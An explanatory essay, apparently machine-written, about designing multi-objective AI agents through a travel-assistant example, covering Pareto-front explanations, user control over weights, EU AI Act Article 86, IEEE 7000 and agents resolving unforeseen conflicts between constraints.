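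Even a user with only one criterion may not prefer the option with the best average. Vamplew, Foale and colleagues (2024), in *Utility-Based Reinforcement Learning*, extend the approach of Hayes and colleagues to tasks with one objective, partly so that agents can take account of risk. Suppose Alice cares only about time, and the direct train takes 7 hours. Another route takes 5 hours if she makes a connection and 12 if she misses it, which happens on one trip in five. That route averages 6.4 hours, but she might reasonably prefer the direct train because she knows when she will arrive.

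### How can a list of options explain a choice?

When the assistant can't rely on one score, it can show Alice the Pareto front, which here consists of all three trips. With the train at the top, the list might read:

- **Train:** lowest emissions, at €180 and 7 hours.
- **Flight:** saves you €60 and 5 hours compared with the train, but emits 220 kg more.
- **Coach:** saves you €120 compared with the train, but takes 7 hours longer and emits 10 kg more.

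This is already a contrastive explanation, because each line gives the strongest reasons for and against giving up the train. It also lets Alice disagree without knowing anything about weights. If she doesn't think 220 kg is worth €60 and five hours, she can take the flight.

In *Tradeoff-Focused Contrastive Explanation for MDP Planning*, Sukkerd, Simmons and Garlan (2020) automated explanations of this kind for a robot that plans a route through a building. The robot weighs travel time, expected collisions and how much it intrudes on people in private areas. For each criterion, it looks for another undominated plan that would do better. It then tells the user what she would gain and lose by switching, and that it judged the gain not worth the loss. If no plan would do better on a criterion, it tells her so.

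The designer has to choose how large an improvement the robot should look for, since comparing two nearly identical plans shows little about a trade-off. In Alice's case, this choice determines which trips she hears about. Suppose the assistant recommends the train, valuing time at €20 per hour and emissions at €1 per kilogram. If it looks for any cheaper trip, it finds the flight, which does better than the coach on time and emissions combined at those prices. The flight is also the only faster trip, so the assistant would never mention the coach. If it looks for a trip at least €100 cheaper than the train, it finds the coach.

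Sukkerd and colleagues tested the explanations on 99 people. Each participant received a list of prices, such as one dollar per second of travel, and judged whether the robot's route was the best available at those prices. In half of the scenarios, the robot had planned its route with different priorities. Everyone saw the route and its expected results, but only one group also saw the explanations, which compared it with up to three alternatives. The study's statistical model implies roughly these rates of correct answers for a typical participant and question:

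| Robot's priorities | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Same as the participant's | 68% | 89% |
| Different from the participant's | 44% | 75% |

This is a large improvement, but smaller than the paper suggests when it describes participants with explanations as 3.8 times more likely to be correct. That figure is a ratio of odds, not probabilities; 3.8 times 68% would be well over 100%. The explanations also raised confidence by 0.42 points on a scale from 0 to 4. In a later talk, *Model-Based Explanation for Automated Decision Making*, Garlan (2021) reported that people without explanations tended to agree with the robot, which is dangerous when its priorities differ from theirs.

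The benefit may have come from seeing the alternatives rather than from the robot's reasons for rejecting them. Participants had exact prices and could use a calculator, so anyone who saw a route with a lower total cost knew that the robot's choice wasn't the best. Real users rarely have exact prices. The result still supports showing people the main alternatives, and Alice's list does this even without a sentence about how much one thing is worth relative to another.

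*TREX* (2026) points out that people usually choose between policies by their scores on each objective, and that most existing tools offer little insight into the behaviour behind those scores. In Alice's table, for example, a seven-hour trip on one train looks the same as a seven-hour trip with four changes.

The front can also be too long to read. Garlan's talk included a method that sorts a robot's possible plans into a few types, such as fast, balanced and unintrusive, so that users can choose a type first. A designer can also apply the limits before making the list. If Alice won't travel for more than ten hours, the list leaves out the coach and she only has to compare two trips.

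Garlan also suggested that an explanation should cover what would happen if the user's priorities changed. With an hour priced at €20, the assistant could tell Alice that it would recommend the flight if a kilogram were worth less than about €0.73 to her. Users can question a fixed weight much more easily when they know the value at which the recommendation would change.

### Who may change the weights?

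A useful rule is to let people change the weights on burdens they bear themselves, but to require another person's agreement before changing a limit that protects that person. For example, Alice should be able to change the price of her own time whenever she likes, but she shouldn't be able to raise her employer's spending limit or loosen a photo agent's limit that protects Bob.

Sometimes several people must agree on the weights. Garlan's talk described a tool in which each person compares the criteria in pairs. The tool checks that each person's answers are consistent, so that nobody puts speed above safety, safety above energy and energy above speed. If people's priorities differ too much, it suggests changes that would bring them closer. One sample suggestion is to persuade the safety expert to give safety less weight. This may be reasonable for a small difference in risk, but it shows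 why the group should agree on fixed limits before negotiating weights.

The agent can also change the weights itself if it learns from what the user does. After Alice has taken three coaches in a row, the assistant might infer that she cares more about money than she used to, though the trains may have been full. It should tell her before changing the weights and let her refuse, because otherwise its recommendations could be based on priorities she has never seen.

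If the agent has kept a set of policies, it can adapt to new weights without further learning. *Adaptive Alignment* (2024) describes two ways to switch policies. The agent can rank all its policies again under the new preferences, or it can move along the Pareto front to the nearest policy in the direction the user asked for. Moving in small steps may feel more predictable, but the agent will take longer to adjust when the user's priorities have changed a lot.

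Sometimes the designer needs to change the criteria. Hayes and colleagues imagine an agent that controls traffic and treats a city's pollution as one objective. A map of the results shows high pollution around a school, so the designers add a separate objective for sensitive places. Similarly, if Alice keeps turning down overnight coaches, she may object to travelling at night more than to the number of hours, and no weight on hours can represent that objection.

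### What do outside rules require?

In the European Union, the law makes some explanations compulsory. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, a person can ask an organisation for "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in a decision and the main elements of that decision. The organisation must have based the decision on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III of the AI Act, which covers areas such as employment and education. Systems for critical infrastructure are exempt. The decision must also have legal or similarly significant effects on the person, who must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.

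This right does not cover Alice's travel assistant, because booking trips is not on the list and she makes the decision herself. The same is true of an agent that recommends who can see her photos. An employer that rejected her job application based on a high-risk system's output could owe her an explanation. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), from the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues that such explanations must enable people to challenge decisions effectively. A plausible justification that had nothing to do with the decision would not enable this, and it would hardly describe the decision's "main elements" either.

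Article 86 of the EU AI Act appears to apply from 2 August 2026, even though the EU has postponed the requirements for Annex III systems. The Digital Omnibus on AI, published in the Official Journal of the European Union on 24 July as *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), moved those requirements from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, as FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) shows. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by the law firm Cuatrecasas, explains that the new schedule concerns Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III; Article 86 is in Chapter IX. The amended text in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* keeps 2 August 2026 as the general starting date and doesn't list Article 86 among the exceptions.

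On that reading, the right already applies. But the EU did postpone Section 1 of Chapter III, which contains the rules that classify a system as high-risk, so it is debatable whether anyone can use the right before December 2027. A cautious organisation would prepare to answer requests now.

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that rely solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. Article 15 entitles people to meaningful information about the logic behind such decisions. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, interprets the AI Act's right to an explanation as relevant only where these provisions don't already provide one. That right could matter most when an employee makes the final decision with a system's help, because the decision is then not solely automated. A separate package of changes to EU data rules is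 still under negotiation, and the law firm Freshfields expects agreement in the first half of 2027.

These laws give the people affected by a decision a right to reasons, but they don't specify which values an agent should respect. IEEE 7000, a standard that the engineering association IEEE published in 2021, sets out a process for deciding this. A project team describes how people will use the system and whom it will affect, then asks those people which values are at stake. The team ranks the values and turns them into requirements that engineers can build and test. For Alice's assistant, concern for the climate might become a requirement to show emissions beside every price. The process makes it harder to overlook a group of affected people or leave a value too vague to act on. But it doesn't supply the right weights, and a team could follow every step and still choose a bad limit.

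### What if limits conflict in a way nobody foresaw?

Suppose Alice has set a limit of 100 kg and has a job interview at nine tomorrow morning. At eight this evening, a strike stops the trains. The coach would arrive an hour late, and the flight would break the limit. Her assistant can't satisfy both requirements, and the designer may not have written a rule for this case.

Jones, Wray and Laird (2026), in *Requirements for Aligned, Dynamic Resolution of Conflicts in Operational Constraints*, analyse what an agent needs to know in such situations. They propose that it should first recognise that the conflict is new, then work out what kind it is and which further information might matter. It can then compare possible responses, choose one and check whether the conflict has gone away. They illustrate this with simulations of an uncrewed ship.

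In one scenario, the ship has urgent orders to return to base when it learns that a sailor has fallen overboard. It turns back to search, but its fuel is limited. A rule that weighs the rescue against the return performs well on average, but it sometimes makes the ship leave after it has spotted the sailor, which most people would regard as abandoning someone. Under another rule, which performed almost as well, the ship gives up the search if fuel runs low before it finds anyone, but never leaves a sailor it has seen. The duty to rescue becomes absolute once the ship spots the sailor, and no single weight on rescue can express that change.

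In another scenario, pirates attack four merchant vessels at once and the ship can help only one. The ship can't choose by ranking its duties, because all four conflicts involve the same duty, so it compares how much ransom it could expect to prevent by going to each vessel. This works well until some vessels install water cannons to defend themselves. If the ship ignores news of the cannons, it wastes its help on the vessels that need it least. The ship also has to judge whether the news is reliable, since a memo from its commanders deserves more trust than a social media post. Ransom is also a questionable measure, because it leaves out the danger to each crew.

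In the most useful scenario for Alice, the ship has to stop a pirate attack but has also seen an unidentified object adrift. It sends a small drone to mark the object with a beacon, deals with the pirates and comes back later. This new option removes the conflict. Alice's assistant could likewise suggest that she ask the interviewer for a video call or a later start. Meanwhile, it could hold a refundable seat on the flight and tell her that only this trip would get her there on time, but that it would put her 150 kg over her limit.

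Jones and colleagues list seven kinds of knowledge an agent needs, including how people understand different duties, what its actions could be used for, and how far to trust its information. None of the ten earlier approaches they reviewed covered all seven. Their analysis relies on scenarios they designed, and they didn't study what people would decide in them. They also don't claim the list is sufficient. For now, a designer has good reason to make the agent ask its user when limits conflict, and to choose in advance a safe default in case the user doesn't reply.

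### How should the designer test the result?

The designer should settle the tests before building the agent, because the tests determine what the agent has to record. For a fixed limit, the designer can generate thousands of trips, including some where every option breaks the limit, and count violations. For matters of degree, the designer learns more by letting people choose from the full list of options and checking how often the agent's recommendation matches their choice. The designer should also check the results separately for travellers who can't fly or can't afford the train.

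The designer could test the explanations by adapting Sukkerd and colleagues' task and deliberately giving the assistant the wrong priorities. Suppose Alice values an hour at €20 and a kilogram at €1, but the assistant uses €0.10 per kilogram and recommends the flight. At her prices, the train is better by €60. If the explanation works, she should notice that something is wrong. Participants should use their own priorities where possible, because people outside a laboratory don't work from a list of prices.

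The designer also needs to compare the agent with a simpler tool. Some participants could get only a table of prices, hours and kilograms, with no recommendation or reasons. If they choose as well as the participants who use the agent, and are as happy with their trips a month later, the table is the better product.
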